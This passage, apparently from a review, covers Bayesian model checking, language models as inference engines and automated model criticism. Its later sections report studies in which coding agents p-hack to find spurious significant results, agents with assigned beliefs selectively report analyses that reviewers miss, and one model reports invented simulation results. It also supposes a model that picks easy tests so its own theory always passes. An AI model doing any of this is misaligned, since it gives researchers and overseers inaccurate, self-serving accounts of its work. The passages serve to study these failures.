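Passing a check is also ambiguous, because errors in the model and in the inference can cancel. Suppose a theory implies a prior for the mean of some quantity, centred on 2 with a standard deviation of 0.1, and 100 observations with a standard deviation of 1 average 0. The prior and the data carry equal weight, so the correct posterior centres on 1 and predicts badly. A faulty inference engine that ignores the prior produces a posterior centred on 0, which predicts well. A reviewer who took this success as support for the theory would be wrong, because the theory implies different predictions.

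An analyst with access to the fitting can test the model more directly. *Detecting Model Misspecification in Bayesian Inverse Problems via Variational Gradient Descent* (Liu, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) compares the usual posterior with a second distribution over θ, chosen so that the model's predictions, averaged over that distribution, fit the data well. If the model is correct, both distributions should narrow to the same value of θ as data accumulate. Suppose instead that a normal model assumes a standard deviation of 1 and the data have a standard deviation of 2. The usual posterior still narrows to a single mean. The second keeps a spread of means with a standard deviation of about 1.7, because averaging the predictions over those means reproduces the data's wider spread. In a study of seismic waves, the comparison distinguished a correct model from ones that had the sensors in the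 wrong places. But Liu and colleagues compute both distributions with the same code, so a bug could affect both.

### An overconfident engine

Suppose 100 observations come from a normal distribution with an unknown mean and a known standard deviation of 1, and the prior is very vague. The posterior for the mean has a standard deviation of 1/√100, or 0.1. A faulty inference engine gets the posterior's centre right but gives a standard deviation of 0.01. Its 95% interval extends 0.02 either side of the centre, but the centre is typically off from the true mean by 0.1, so the interval covers the true mean about 16% of the time.

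Real engines have this fault. *A Trust Crisis In Simulation-Based Inference?* (2021) showed that the algorithms then in use could produce overconfident posteriors. *Towards Reliable Simulation-based Inference* (2026) argues that overconfidence is more harmful than excessive caution, because it can lead scientists to reject a true theory, while excessive caution only keeps them from rejecting some false ones.

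*A Comprehensive Guide to Simulation-based Inference in Computational Biology* (2024) recommends posterior predictive checks partly to ensure that posteriors are not overconfident. The checks give no such assurance here, because the engine's predictions for single observations have a variance of 1.0001, compared with 1.01 for a correct engine, and both engines centre them on the same value. The 2025 guide warns that a posterior collapsed onto the single best-fitting value might pass perfectly. Such a posterior gives the plug-in p-value, which is closer to uniform than the posterior predictive p-value. An overconfident engine can therefore look better calibrated than a correct one when both are checked on the fitting data.

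New data help, but how much depends on the statistic. Suppose the reviewer collects many analyses of this kind and compares each one's prediction with one new observation. The squared distance between observation and prediction averages 1.01, while the engine implies an average of 1.0001. The average of n squared distances has a standard error of about √(2/n), so the difference of 0.0099 equals 1.96 standard errors when n is about 80,000. With that many analyses, a check at the 5% level would detect the difference only about half the time.

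The mean of a fresh batch is far more informative. Over m observations the individual noise averages out, leaving a variance of 1/m, but the error in the engine's centre is the same for all of them. The distance between the batch mean and the centre therefore has variance 1/m + 0.01, while the engine implies 1/m + 0.0001. If ρ is the square root of the ratio of these variances, Li and Huggins's formula for a single split, 2Φ(−1.96/ρ), gives the chance of detection at the 5% level:

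| Observations in the fresh batch | ρ | Chance of detecting the fault |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.005 | 5.1% |
| 100 | 1.4 | 16% |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 54% |
| 10,000 | 7.1 | 78% |
| Unlimited | 10 | 84% |

The chance of detecting the fault from one fit stops at 84% because the engine's centre is sometimes close to the true mean by luck, and the fit then gives no sign of trouble. Using several fits avoids this limit. With 25 separate data sets and a fresh batch of 100 observations for each (2,500 in all), a test for unusually large distances detects the fault about 80% of the time.

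Batches of predictions are more informative than single predictions because uncertainty about θ affects how predictions vary together. Suppose a system gives a coin a 50% chance of landing heads. It may treat the coin as fair, or as equally likely to have two heads or two tails. The forecast for the next toss is the same in both cases, but the chance of two heads in a row is 25% in the first and 50% in the second. *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024) makes the general point that a system's uncertainty about the underlying rate can be determined from simulated sequences but not from forecasts of one outcome. *Epistemic Neural Networks* (2021) illustrates this with image labels. In *The Neural Testbed* (2021), methods that were about equally good at single predictions differed clearly when researchers scored ten predictions together.

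### When the data depend only on a sum

Some inference errors can't be detected with any amount of data of the same kind. Suppose every patient in a trial receives both a drug and physiotherapy, which improve a health score by a and b points, so the data depend only on a + b. Give a and b independent normal priors with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and suppose the trial is large enough to show that a + b is 2. The correct posterior for a has mean 1 and standard deviation 0.71, with b equal to 2 − a. A faulty engine returns a posterior concentrated near a = 2 and b = 0, but its predictions for patients who receive both treatments are the same as those from the correct posterior.

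Both engines simulate the same data because a + b is 2 in every draw. Every test statistic therefore gives the same p-value for both, no matter how many new patients receive the two treatments together. Yet a hospital that relied on the faulty engine might stop offering physiotherapy. Results from patients who had only the drug would reveal the error, but the trial included no such patients.

A reviewer with access to the engine could find these faults without data from new patients. In simulation-based calibration, the reviewer draws parameters from the prior, simulates data from them, has the engine fit those data, and checks whether its posteriors cover the known parameters as often as they should. The faulty engine's narrow interval for the parameter a would almost never contain the known value. Ten refits would also expose the overconfident engine, since its 95% intervals cover the true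 value only 16% of the time. However, as the 2025 guide notes, an engine that ignores the data and returns the prior also passes this test. A predictive check would usually catch that engine, so a reviewer with full access has reason to use both.

If the likelihood has a formula, the reviewer can instead recompute the probability of each draw. *An Introduction to Bayesian and Frequentist Simulation-Based Inference with Machine Learning* (2026) describes giving each draw the weight

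w = p(y | θ) p(θ) / q(θ | y)

where q(θ | y) is the probability density that the engine assigned to it. An exact engine gives every draw the same weight. The overconfident engine draws too rarely from the outer parts of the posterior, so a draw two of its reported standard deviations from the centre gets about seven times the weight of one at the centre. The weights can't reveal a region of the posterior from which the engine never draws.

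### Checks on hidden and derived quantities

*Model Criticism in Latent Space* (Seth, Murray and Williams, 2017) describes a test for reviewers who can see an engine's draws of hidden quantities but can't refit the model. If the model generated the data, one posterior draw of the hidden quantities is distributed like a draw from the prior, which is also the basis of uniform parametrization checks. A single value is weak evidence, so the test pools quantities that share a prior. Suppose the trial's model gave each of 1,000 patients a separate a and b, and the data showed a + b precisely for each patient. The drawn values of a should then look like 1,000 draws from the prior. An engine that attributed each patient's whole sum to the drug would produce values of a with a standard deviation of 1.41 instead of 1, and zeros for every b.

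Pooling is much less useful against overconfidence. Suppose many groups have 100 observations each, and their means share a normal prior with standard deviation 1. The overconfident engine's draws of these means have a variance of 0.99 instead of 1, so the check would need about 80,000 groups to detect the difference. Seth and colleagues also suggest checking the real data against the draw, which works far better here. A correct draw of a group's mean typically differs from the average of its observations by 0.1, while the faulty engine's draw differs by about 0.01. Three groups are enough to detect the fault almost every time.

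Seth and colleagues assume that the sampling program worked properly, so they attribute any mismatch to the model. A reviewer who can't assume this can't tell from a mismatch whether the model or the program is at fault.

Mistakes can also arise after inference, when an analyst calculates something from the parameters. Sennhenn-Reulen (2025), in *Prior-Posterior Derived-Predictive Consistency Checks for Post-Estimation Calculated Quantities of Interest (QOI-Check)*, gives an example from forestry. The model describes how much a tree's diameter grows in five years, and the logarithm of expected growth varies normally between forest stands, with standard deviation σ. To find the growth of an average tree 30 cm wide, an analyst might set the stand effect to zero and calculate exp(β₀ + 30β₁). This is too low, because the extra growth in good stands outweighs the shortfall in poor ones. The correct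 average is

exp(β₀ + 30β₁ + σ²/2)

If σ were 0.5, the simpler calculation would be 12% too low. Comparing real and simulated trees would not reveal the mistake, because the model and the engine are both correct. Sennhenn-Reulen's check simulates data from known parameters, refits the model, and compares the calculated quantity with predictions for a population. The analyst has to define that population, because an "average tree" might come from the stands in the sample or from a wider forest. An AI system's answer is often a derived quantity too, so realistic simulated data don't guarantee that the answer is correct.

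### Language models as inference engines

A language model can learn a task from examples in its prompt without any change to its weights. Researchers call this in-context learning, and several have proposed that it approximates Bayesian inference, with a hidden θ that nobody has written down.

Predictions alone can refute this proposal. A theorem by Bruno de Finetti implies that if a system gives every ordering of a sequence the same probability, its predictions match those of a Bayesian model with independent outcomes given θ. Falck and colleagues tested a consequence called the martingale property: adding simulated outcomes to the data must leave the forecast unchanged on average. For the twenty yes/no outcomes, the forecast for the next one is 8/22. If the analyst simulates an outcome and adds it to the data, the forecast becomes 9/23 after a one and 8/23 after a zero, and the average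 is

(8/22)(9/23) + (14/22)(8/23) = 8/22

If the average shifts, no Bayesian model in which order is irrelevant could have produced the forecasts.

Falck and colleagues tested models including Llama 2, Mistral 7B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. After 50 yes/no outcomes, most models satisfied the martingale property over the next 25 simulated outcomes, but violations were more frequent when the simulation ran to 100. With normally distributed numbers, nearly all the models clearly violated it in the main test. In Llama 2 and GPT-3.5, uncertainty also shrank more slowly than it should as data accumulated, and GPT-3.5 was overconfident when it had few examples. The researchers concluded that in-context learning in these models is not Bayesian.

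A system can satisfy the property without good inference. One that forecasts 50% whatever the data satisfies it perfectly. But a reviewer can detect the overconfident engine without any new outcomes by adding each simulated observation to the data and refitting. The engine's centre moves as this is repeated, and over a long sequence the standard deviation of its movement approaches 0.1, ten times the uncertainty the engine first reported.

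Jesson, Beltran-Velez and Blei (2024), in *Can Generative AI Solve Your In-Context Learning Problem?*, use the same feedback to construct a predictive check for systems that don't release θ:

1. The model generates further examples one at a time, and the reviewer adds each to the prompt. The extended prompt stands in for a draw of θ.
2. The model generates a set of replicated examples from the extended prompt.
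3. The reviewer computes how improbable the replicated examples and some held-out real ones are, given that prompt.
4. After many repetitions, the p-value is the share in which the replicated examples were at least as improbable as the real ones.

They prove that this equals the posterior predictive p-value of a realized discrepancy when the added sequence is infinitely long and the predictions come from a suitable Bayesian model. They added only 10 examples when testing Llama 2 on language tasks, but the p-value still did better than chance at separating tasks the model could do, such as classifying news stories, from tasks where it barely beat guessing, such as matching medical questions. So the check has some use even if the Bayesian assumption is only roughly true. However, a low p-value may mean either that the model's implicit assumptions don't suit the task or that its predictions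 aren't Bayesian at all.

A later paper, *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization* (Chlon, Khamis and colleagues, 2025), accepts that reordering the examples changes a model's predictions, which rules out exact Bayesian inference, but measures how much this matters. For two Qwen2.5 models with 256 examples, the loss compared with exact Bayesian prediction was between 0.011 and 0.039 bits per prediction in simple tasks. This loss is small, but that doesn't show that the model's uncertainty about θ is right. The overconfident engine loses only about 0.00004 bits per prediction, even though its posterior is ten times too narrow.

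In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) had Llama 3.1 8B answer the same multiple-choice question repeatedly, with its earlier answers in the prompt. The average forecast drifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled. They note that a stable average is necessary but not sufficient for the martingale property.

In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) asked five models for the posterior itself, in problems where it can be calculated exactly. Each problem used an invented world with eight classes of protein and six possible experiments, and the prompt gave the prior and all the relevant probabilities. None of the models updated accurately without a reasoning mode. The three that had one came close to the exact posterior when they used it.

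They also asked three models for probabilities of related events, such as a film's rating passing different thresholds. When they asked in separate conversations, the answers usually contradicted one another in more than half of cases. Contradictions were much rarer within a single conversation. A reviewer who questions a model in separate conversations therefore can't assume the answers come from one posterior.

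In a harder version of the protein problem, the likelihood had no formula. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 2025 model, identified the need for a simulation, but it couldn't run one and sometimes reported invented results. When Filbry and colleagues let it run code, it wrote a working simulation and its posteriors closely matched theirs.

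## Who chooses the test statistics, and how well language models do it

A predictive check can detect a fault only if the fault changes the test statistic, so its power depends heavily on who chooses the statistic. With the twenty yes/no outcomes, a reviewer who counted only the yeses would not have doubted that the outcomes were independent.

Experts usually start from an assumption they doubt and work out what the data would look like if it were false. A Poisson model assumes that the variance of the counts equals their mean, so an analyst who doubts this computes the ratio of the two. Experts need to know the subject as well as statistics to do this. Someone who has run a laboratory may guess that missed appointments cluster at certain times of day, which may not occur to someone who sees only a column of ones and zeros. This approach is also hard to apply to a neural network, because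 nobody has written down its assumptions.

### Searching for the largest difference

One alternative is to let a computer search for the statistic. In 2015, Lloyd and Ghahramani, in *Statistical Model Criticism using Kernel Two Sample Tests*, proposed looking for the function whose average differs most between real and simulated data. Their method uses a kernel, a measure of similarity that is high for two observations close together and falls towards zero as they move apart. For any possible observation x, the witness function is

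f(x) = average similarity of x to the simulated data − average similarity of x to the real data

The function f is positive where the model produces too many observations and negative where it produces too few. Among smooth functions of a limited size, a rescaled version of f has the largest difference in averages. That difference, called the maximum mean discrepancy, is the test statistic.

Lloyd and Ghahramani fitted a normal distribution to Newcomb's 66 measurements of the speed of light and got a p-value below 0.001. The witness function was negative in the centre of the data and positive on either side, because the two outliers had made the fitted curve too wide. When they left the outliers out of the fit but kept them in the check, the p-value rose to about 0.5. The new model gives the outlier at −44 practically no chance, but two points out of 66 hardly affect the average of a smooth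 function. Lloyd and Ghahramani do not consider this a failure, since a test that looks for too many kinds of difference has little power. But it means that whoever chooses the kernel still decides which faults the check can find.

The method as first described also ignores the order of the observations. For yes/no outcomes, any function of a single outcome takes only two values, so its average depends only on the share of ones. The search would therefore never discover the number of switches between zeros and ones, which depends on their order.

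Kernel methods work poorly when each observation has many dimensions, so Lloyd and Ghahramani first reduced images of handwritten digits to two dimensions. They trained 1,500 copies of an early type of generative network and took one image of each digit from every copy. The images looked like digits, but every test gave a p-value below 0.001. The witness function picked out images of the wrong digit, such as a 0 where the network should have generated a 7. A deeper network mostly generated the right digits, but some had faded patches.

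A more flexible search is more likely to find a difference that arose by chance. Kübler, Jitkrittum and colleagues (2021), in *A Witness Two-Sample Test*, therefore learn the witness function from one part of the data and test it on another. *AutoML Two-Sample Test* (2022) points out that training a classifier to tell two data sets apart is a version of the same idea, and that a function with graded outputs has more power than one with only yes-or-no outputs.

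### Box's loop and CriticAL

Statisticians call the cycle of building, fitting and criticising a model Box's loop, after George Box. *Automated Statistical Model Discovery with Language Models* (Li, Fox and Goodman, 2024) automates this cycle. One language model writes candidate models as programs, standard software fits them, and a second language model comments on the results to guide the next round. The second language model receives the data, the candidmaties' scores, and the means and variances of their predictions, but it does not choose any test statistics.

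Li, Vajipey and colleagues (2024), in *CriticAL*, added that step:

1. A language model reads a description of the data set and the code of the statistical model. It does not see the data or the simulations.
2. It writes several test statistics as short Python functions, each aimed at an assumption that might be wrong.
3. Ordinary software runs every function on the real and simulated data and computes posterior predictive p-values.
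4. The software adjusts the p-values for the number of statistics and keeps those below a threshold.
5. The language model explains each remaining discrepancy in words, for whoever will revise the model.

The language model can write a function to test for a fault that isn't there, but the p-value usually won't be significant. People can also read and run the functions, many of which compare subgroups. For a model of radon levels in houses, one function computed how much the spread of the measurements differed between basements and first floors, which an overall variance would not show.

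CriticAL's p-values are one-sided, so in the twenty outcomes the filter would discard the number of switches, whose p-value is close to 1. The number of matching neighbouring pairs contains the same information but has a p-value of 0.029. A two-sided p-value would remove this dependence on how the language model defines the statistic.

### What the experiments found

Li and colleagues first simulated radon data that depended on the floor of the house and the uranium level, and added two irrelevant columns. They then criticised a model that left out the floor. CriticAL produced 20 critiques, of which five passed a 1% threshold, and four of those identified the floor. A language model that was simply given the data and predictions produced generic advice, and revisions based on it often added every available column.

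To measure CriticAL's error rates, researchers paired data with three correct models and three faulty ones, such as a normal model for data with long tails. They generated 20 data sets for each pair and had CriticAL propose 24 statistics each time. The false-alarm rate stayed close to the chosen threshold. At every false-alarm rate, CriticAL detected more faults than a fixed pair of statistics, the mean and the variance. Those two are a weak baseline because a normal model has a parameter to fit each of them. CriticAL proposed kurtosis, a standard measure of tail weight that most statisticians would also have tried.

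The next experiment used 36 pairs of published models and real data sets. Two language models judged CriticAL's critiques against those of a simpler language-model critic. They preferred CriticAL's about 97% of the time for transparency, 98% for fit to the particular model and 76% for usefulness in revising it. Three doctoral students who judged ten of the pairs mostly agreed.

Finally, a language model used the critiques to revise the published models. The best revision beat the original in leave-one-out prediction by more than two standard errors on 82% of data sets. CriticAL's revisions beat those from a critic that saw only the model's code by the same margin on 53% of data sets and lost on 29%. Li and colleagues reported the best of several revisions for each data set, which favours the revised models. They also chose a loose threshold of 0.15 for the adjusted p-values after looking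 at the distribution of the p-values.

Because the language model never saw the data, it missed some obvious problems, including a probabilistic model that predicted negative values for a quantity that can't be negative. Li and colleagues used GPT-4 Turbo, a model from early 2024, so their results may understate what current models can do.

*AUTO-PSYCH* (Prystawski, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) adapts CriticAL for psychological theories. Its critic proposes eight statistics and tests each at the 5% level. *Model Discovery Agent* (2026) uses an earlier language-model version of Box's loop as a baseline.

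*AutoStan* (Dürr, 2026) uses no critic. A coding agent edits a Bayesian model, sees a score for how well it predicts held-out data along with any warnings from the sampling program, and keeps or reverses the change. In one test, about 6% of the training data were extreme outliers. The agent started with a straight line and normal noise. After 11 rounds it had a curve with a separate component for outliers, and the estimated share of outliers was close to 6%. The score alone shows whether a change helped, but not which feature of the data the model still misses. Reusing the same held-out data also caused mild overfitting. On one data set the agent's model scored slightly better than the true one, and on another the agent added a bend that did not exist.

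### The cost of many tests

A critic that tries many statistics will eventually reject a correct model by chance. With eight independent, calibrated statistics at the 5% level, a correct model fails at least one 34% of the time (1 − 0.95⁸). With 24 such statistics, the number used in CriticAL, it fails at least one 71% of the time.

The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of statistics, which gives 0.05/8 = 0.00625 for eight. The chance of at least one false alarm cannot exceed the sum of the separate chances, 8 × 0.00625 = 5%, even if the statistics are related to one another. CriticAL applies the same correction by multiplying each p-value by the number of statistics.

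Posterior predictive p-values change these figures because they bunch around one half. The table uses Robins and colleagues' large-sample formula for eight independent two-sided tests, where r² is again the share of each statistic's variance that the fitted parameters explain. The last column is for a fault that affects only one of the eight statistics and that a single calibrated 5% test of that statistic would detect 80% of the time.

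| r² | At least one false alarm, each test at 5% | At least one false alarm, with Bonferroni | Chance that the affected statistic reveals the fault, with Bonferroni |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 34% | 4.9% | 53% |
| 0.1 | 22% | 2.0% | 41% |
| 0.25 | 9% | 0.3% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 0.5% | 0.002% | 3% |

If eight independent statistics each had an r² of about 0.28, the same as the number of switches, their combined false-alarm rate would be about 7% without any correction. A critic like AUTO-PSYCH's, which makes no correction, may therefore raise far too many false alarms or almost none, depending on the statistics it picks. With held-out data, the p-values are approximately calibrated, so the first row applies whichever statistics the critic picks.

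With a Bonferroni correction, adding weak statistics can also mask the result of a strong one. The matching-pairs statistic has a p-value of 0.029 by itself, but its adjusted p-value is 0.23 as one of eight statistics and 0.69 as one of 24. Someone who wanted to protect the independence model could therefore propose this statistic along with 23 useless ones.

Using too few simulations can also make a correct model appear to fail. If none of the simulated data sets reaches the observed value of a statistic, the estimated p-value is zero, and it stays zero after any correction for multiple testing. With 100 simulated data sets and 24 independent, calibrated statistics, a correct model has a 21% chance of producing at least one zero, so a reviewer who uses this many statistics needs thousands of simulations.

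### Choosing a statistic after seeing the results

A Bonferroni correction accounts for the statistics a critic reports, but not for others it would have reported if the data had looked different. Kruschke was able to reject a true model with just one statistic because he chose the statistic after seeing the plot.

Coding agents make the same kind of search very easy. Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026), in *Inference After Coding Agents*, gave four agents simulated data in which every true effect was zero and asked for one compelling, defensible finding. The agents reported a significant result between 54% and 98% of the time, with Claude Opus 5.5 the lowest and GPT-6.1-Sol at 88%. Some agents corrected for multiple testing themselves, but this did not solve the problem because they had chosen which analyses to count after looking at the data.

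Gunsilius and colleagues correct the p-value by restarting the agent, which, unlike a human analyst, can begin again with no memory of its first attempt. They run the agent's chosen analysis on many random subsets of the data and separate the subsets that give a p-value at least as low as the original from the rest. They then restart the agent on subsets of both kinds and record how often it chooses the same analysis. If it does so twice as often on the low-p-value subsets as it does overall, they double the original p-value, so 0.03 becomes 0.06. In simulations, this brought the false alarm rate close to 5%. The method needs many runs and an agent that chooses the same analysis reasonably often.

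The same study is a reason not to rely on an agent's promise to be careful. On data about immigration and support for welfare, GPT-6-Luna explicitly tried to limit its own search, yet it was 2.42 times as likely to choose its analysis again when the result was significant. AUTO-PSYCH's critic is instructed to commit to its statistics before computing any p-values, but this is a weaker safeguard than withholding the data, as CriticAL does. Even then, a language model may have memorized a well-known data set during training.

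Preregistration, in which researchers publish their plan before collecting data, has a similar weakness when a language model supplies the measurements. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) points out that researchers can run the analysis privately, revise it until it works and only then register it. As the title suggests, the remedy is to register the analysis for a language model that does not exist yet.

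Fresh data allow more freedom. A critic can study one part of the data as closely as it likes, fix its statistics, and then compute them on a part it has not seen. Huang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications*, extend this to a series of tests in a system called POPPER. A language model may use earlier results to design the next test, provided that it hasn't seen the data for that test. The system converts each p-value into an e-value, a measure of evidence whose average is at most 1 when the null hypothesis is true:

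e = κ p^(κ − 1), with κ between 0 and 1

POPPER multiplies the e-values and rejects the null hypothesis at the 5% level if the product reaches 20. With κ = ½, a p-value of 1 halves the product and a p-value of 0.0088 multiplies it by 5.3. The system can stop at any point without raising the false-alarm rate above 5%. Its null hypothesis is usually that two things are unrelated, but the same arithmetic works when the null hypothesis is a model under review.

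### When one system writes both the theory and the tests

A language model that both writes a theory and chooses its tests may overlook the same possibility in both tasks. It may also have an incentive to choose easy tests, for instance if its developers reward it for theories that pass. It could make the theory pass every time without falsifying any results, by reporting eight statistics that the fitted parameters control.

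Reviewers may not notice this kind of selection. Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, gave agents opposing beliefs about four disputed questions, such as whether immigration reduces support for welfare. Each agent fitted 100 models and chose one to report. The reports tended to agree with the assigned beliefs, and on immigration the gap between the two sides was 72% as large as the one between human research teams with opposing views. An AI reviewer found no major methodological error in 86% of the 160 reports. Three-person panels of human experts reviewed a sample of 40, and a majority of the panel agreed for 78% of them. The individual analyses were defensible, and the bias came from which ones the agents tried and reported.

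*AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026) found a smaller effect when it told two agents to choose, among defensible analyses, the one closest to a hypothesis. The share of significantly negative estimates rose from 19% to 26% for one agent and from 23% to 25% for the other, which could be chance. The instruction mainly changed how one of them worded its conclusion. Agents' behaviour seems to vary with the model and the task, so a reviewer can't assume that a new system is either biased or neutral.

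It is safest for someone else to choose the statistics and keep them from the theorist until the theory is final. If the theorist's developers supply the tests, a reviewer can measure the tests' power by simulating data with long runs, extreme values or shifts over time. The reviewer has the theorist fit its theory to each simulated dataset and counts how often the proposed statistics reject the fitted theory. Statistics that the fitted parameters control will miss most of these features.

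### Comparing language models with experts

None of these studies shows that language models find faults that experts miss. CriticAL's revisions did improve on models written by experts, but many of those models were deliberately simple. For example, the collection includes a radon model that ignores differences between counties alongside several that allow for them, so experts already knew of that fault.

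POPPER comes closer to a direct comparison, because nine biostatisticians and computational biologists did the same tasks as the system. The system matched their performance in about a tenth of the time, but the task was to judge biological hypotheses, not to find faults in a fitted model. Miao, Mu and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Fisher-R1* that current agents do not reliably choose and carry out the right test when given only a hypothesis and a data set. A model they trained for this purpose did better than GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, so training can remove some of this weakness.

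A convincing comparison would give experts and language models the same fitted models, background information and number of statistics. Both would choose their statistics before anyone computed a p-value on held-out data. Some of the fitted models would contain faults planted by a third party, so that the organisers could count both discoveries and false alarms. Others would describe real data collected after the language model's training, because textbooks and papers already discuss the flaws of well-known models. Nobody knows all the faults in a model of real data, so a discovery there would count only if it appeared again in a new sample. The main result would be how many confirmed faults the language model found that the experts missed, compared with how many a second group of experts would have added.

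## Whether accurate predictions show that a theory is right

A theory can pass every check a skilled critic proposes and still be wrong, because a different theory may predict the same data almost equally well. More data can help separate the two, but where the data come from usually matters more.

### A line and a curve

Suppose one theory says that y = x and another that y = sin x, and each measurement of y has normal noise with a standard deviation of 0.05. When x is small, the theories nearly agree, because x − sin x is about x³/6. The average of n measurements has a standard error of 0.05/√n, so the gap between the theories equals two standard errors when

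n = (2 × 0.05)² / (x − sin x)²

| x | Gap between the theories | Measurements needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.00017 | 360,000 |
| 0.2 | 0.0013 | 5,600 |
| 0.5 | 0.021 | 24 |
| 1.0 | 0.16 | 1 |
| 1.5 | 0.50 | 1 |

With 1,000 measurements at x = 0.2, a calibrated 5% check would reject the wrong theory only about 13% of the time. At x = 1.5, the gap is ten times the noise, so a single measurement is enough to reject it.

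Physicists use both formulas for the force that pulls a pendulum back towards the vertical, with x as the angle in radians. The sine is correct, and the line is an approximation for small swings. An angle of 0.2 radians is about 11 degrees, and 1.5 radians is about 86 degrees.

Fitting makes the theories even harder to separate. If the line's slope is unknown, fitting it to measurements at x = 0.2 gives a slope of about 0.993, which makes the line and the curve agree exactly at that point. Further measurements at 0.2 could not tell them apart, but at x = 1.5 the fitted line predicts 1.49 and the curve predicts 1.00.

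### Theories of how people judge randomness

Prystawski and colleagues built AUTO-PSYCH, a system of AI agents that looks for psychological theories and runs its own experiments to test them. They used it to study which sequences of coin flips people find random. Most people think HTHTHTHT looks less random than HTTHHHTH, although a fair coin produces both equally often. Participants saw two sequences of up to eight flips and chose the one that looked more random.

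The researchers supplied four starting theories based on earlier work. In one, people compare a sequence with a mental prototype, which has a typical share of heads and a typical rate of switching. In another, they reason in a roughly Bayesian way about whether a fair coin or some more regular process produced the sequence. The other two theories concern how hard the sequence is to compress and whether its longest run is typical of what people see through a limited memory. Each theory is a program that gives the probability of each choice. A round has four steps:

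1. From the second round on, a theorist agent states at least one new hypothesis in plain language and writes it as a program.
2. A design agent proposes 100 to 300 pairs of sequences, and software selects the 32 that it expects to separate the theories best.
3. Another agent builds the experiment, puts it online and recruits 40 participants.
4. Software fits the theories to the data. A critic agent looks for patterns that the best one misses, and a theorist agent proposes revisions. After two cycles of this, the best theory joins the list for the next round.

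The software selects pairs by their expected information gain. For a candidate pair c, this is

EIG(c) = H(M) − Σ P(r | c) H(M | r, c)

where the sum runs over the possible responses r. H(M) is the entropy of the probabilities given to the theories, a measure of how uncertain the choice between them is. H(M | r, c) is the entropy that would remain after response r. With two equally probable theories, H(M) is 1 bit. If one theory predicts that 90% of people will choose the left sequence and the other predicts 10%, a single answer is worth 0.53 bits on average. If they predict 60% and 50%, it is worth 0.007 bits, so it would take about 70 such answers to provide as much information. If both predict 90%, the answer is worth nothing, however accurate the prediction.

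Prystawski and colleagues first tested the system on simulated participants who followed a known theory. Some of these theories were deliberately implausible, such as one in which longer runs look more random. The system consistently found a theory that matched the true one better than any starting theory did. But the researchers measured the match by comparing predictions, so this test doesn't show that the system recovered the right mental process.

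They then ran the whole procedure three times with human participants, for three rounds each. The winning theories from all three replicates, refitted to the pooled data of about 11,000 choices, compare with the starting theories as follows:

| Theory | Origin | R² | Typical error | Score behind the best (standard error) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from a prototype | Replicate 1 | 0.664 | 0.131 | – |
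| Evidence from each flip, discounted by distance from a prototype | Replicate 2 | 0.651 | 0.133 | 28 (9) |
| Evidence from each run, discounted in the same way | Replicate 2 | 0.635 | 0.136 | 46 (9) |
| Bayesian reasoning, with a penalty for too even a balance | Replicate 3 | 0.587 | 0.145 | 102 (17) |
| Bayesian reasoning | Starting theory | 0.563 | 0.149 | 130 (19) |
| Simple prototype | Starting theory | 0.513 | 0.158 | 213 (19) |
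| Compressibility | Starting theory | 0.316 | 0.187 | 509 (32) |
| Longest run in a memory window | Starting theory | 0.310 | 0.187 | 507 (33) |

R² is the share of the variation in choices between pairs that a theory accounts for. Because people's answers are noisy, Prystawski and colleagues estimate that no theory could exceed 0.80. By that estimate, the best theory accounts for 83% of the variation that any theory could explain. The typical error is the root mean squared difference between predicted and observed shares. The score measures leave-one-out prediction.

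The four winners made similar predictions. The largest typical difference between any two was 0.092, or about nine percentage points in the share of people choosing a given sequence. Yet they describe different mental processes. Three involve comparison with a prototype, while the fourth involves reasoning about what produced the sequence. Someone who saw only the third replicate would have reached a different theory of the mind from someone who saw only the first.

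However, the pooled choices favour the best prototype theory over the Bayesian winner by six standard errors. A typical difference of 0.092 is also large enough to detect. On a single pair, it would take about 120 answers to reach two standard errors, but a full round collects 1,280. If the 32 pairs showed that typical difference and the answers were independent, one round would separate the theories by more than six standard errors. The replicates disagreed partly because each compared only the starting theories and those its own agents had proposed. Expected information gain has the same limit, since it can't select an experiment to separate theories that nobody has proposed.

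Another weakness of the selection is that, according to the design agent's instructions, the software computes the theories' predictions from their priors, before fitting. Two theories may disagree about a pair at that stage but agree once fitted to the data, as the line and the curve do at x = 0.2. Selecting pairs on which the fitted theories disagree would make the test stricter.

### Predicting orbits without the law of gravity

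Nobody knows which theory is true in AUTO-PSYCH, but planetary motion allows a cleaner test because Newton's law gives the right answer. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, to predict the positions of planets. The 109-million-parameter model learned from 10 million simulated solar systems. On new systems, its predictions had an R² above 0.9999. Even 100 steps ahead, its mean squared error was about a thousandth of the error from assuming that each planet stays where it is.

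To find out whether the network had learned Newtonian mechanics, Vafa and colleagues developed the inductive bias probe. A network's inductive bias is its tendency to extrapolate in one way rather than another when it has few examples. The probe works as follows:

1. The researcher picks a theory and lists the quantities that matter in it, called the state. For orbits, these are the masses, relative positions and relative velocities.
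2. The researcher creates many small data sets in which the output depends only on the state.
3. The researcher fine-tunes a separate copy of the network on each data set, which means training it a little further, and records its predictions for other inputs.
4. The researcher compares these predictions with those of an oracle, a simple model that receives the true state.

If the network organizes orbits by their Newtonian state, its copies should make similar predictions for orbits in similar states. Vafa and colleagues tested this with 100 data sets of 100 examples each. The network often made similar predictions for orbits in very different states, and different ones for orbits in nearly the same state.

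They also fine-tuned the network to predict the strength of the gravitational force, then used software to search for a short formula that matched its predictions. The correct law is

F ∝ m₁m₂/r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses and r is the distance between them. From five samples of solar systems, the software found five different formulas. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), in which distance plays no part. For the oracle, the same procedure found the correct law every time.

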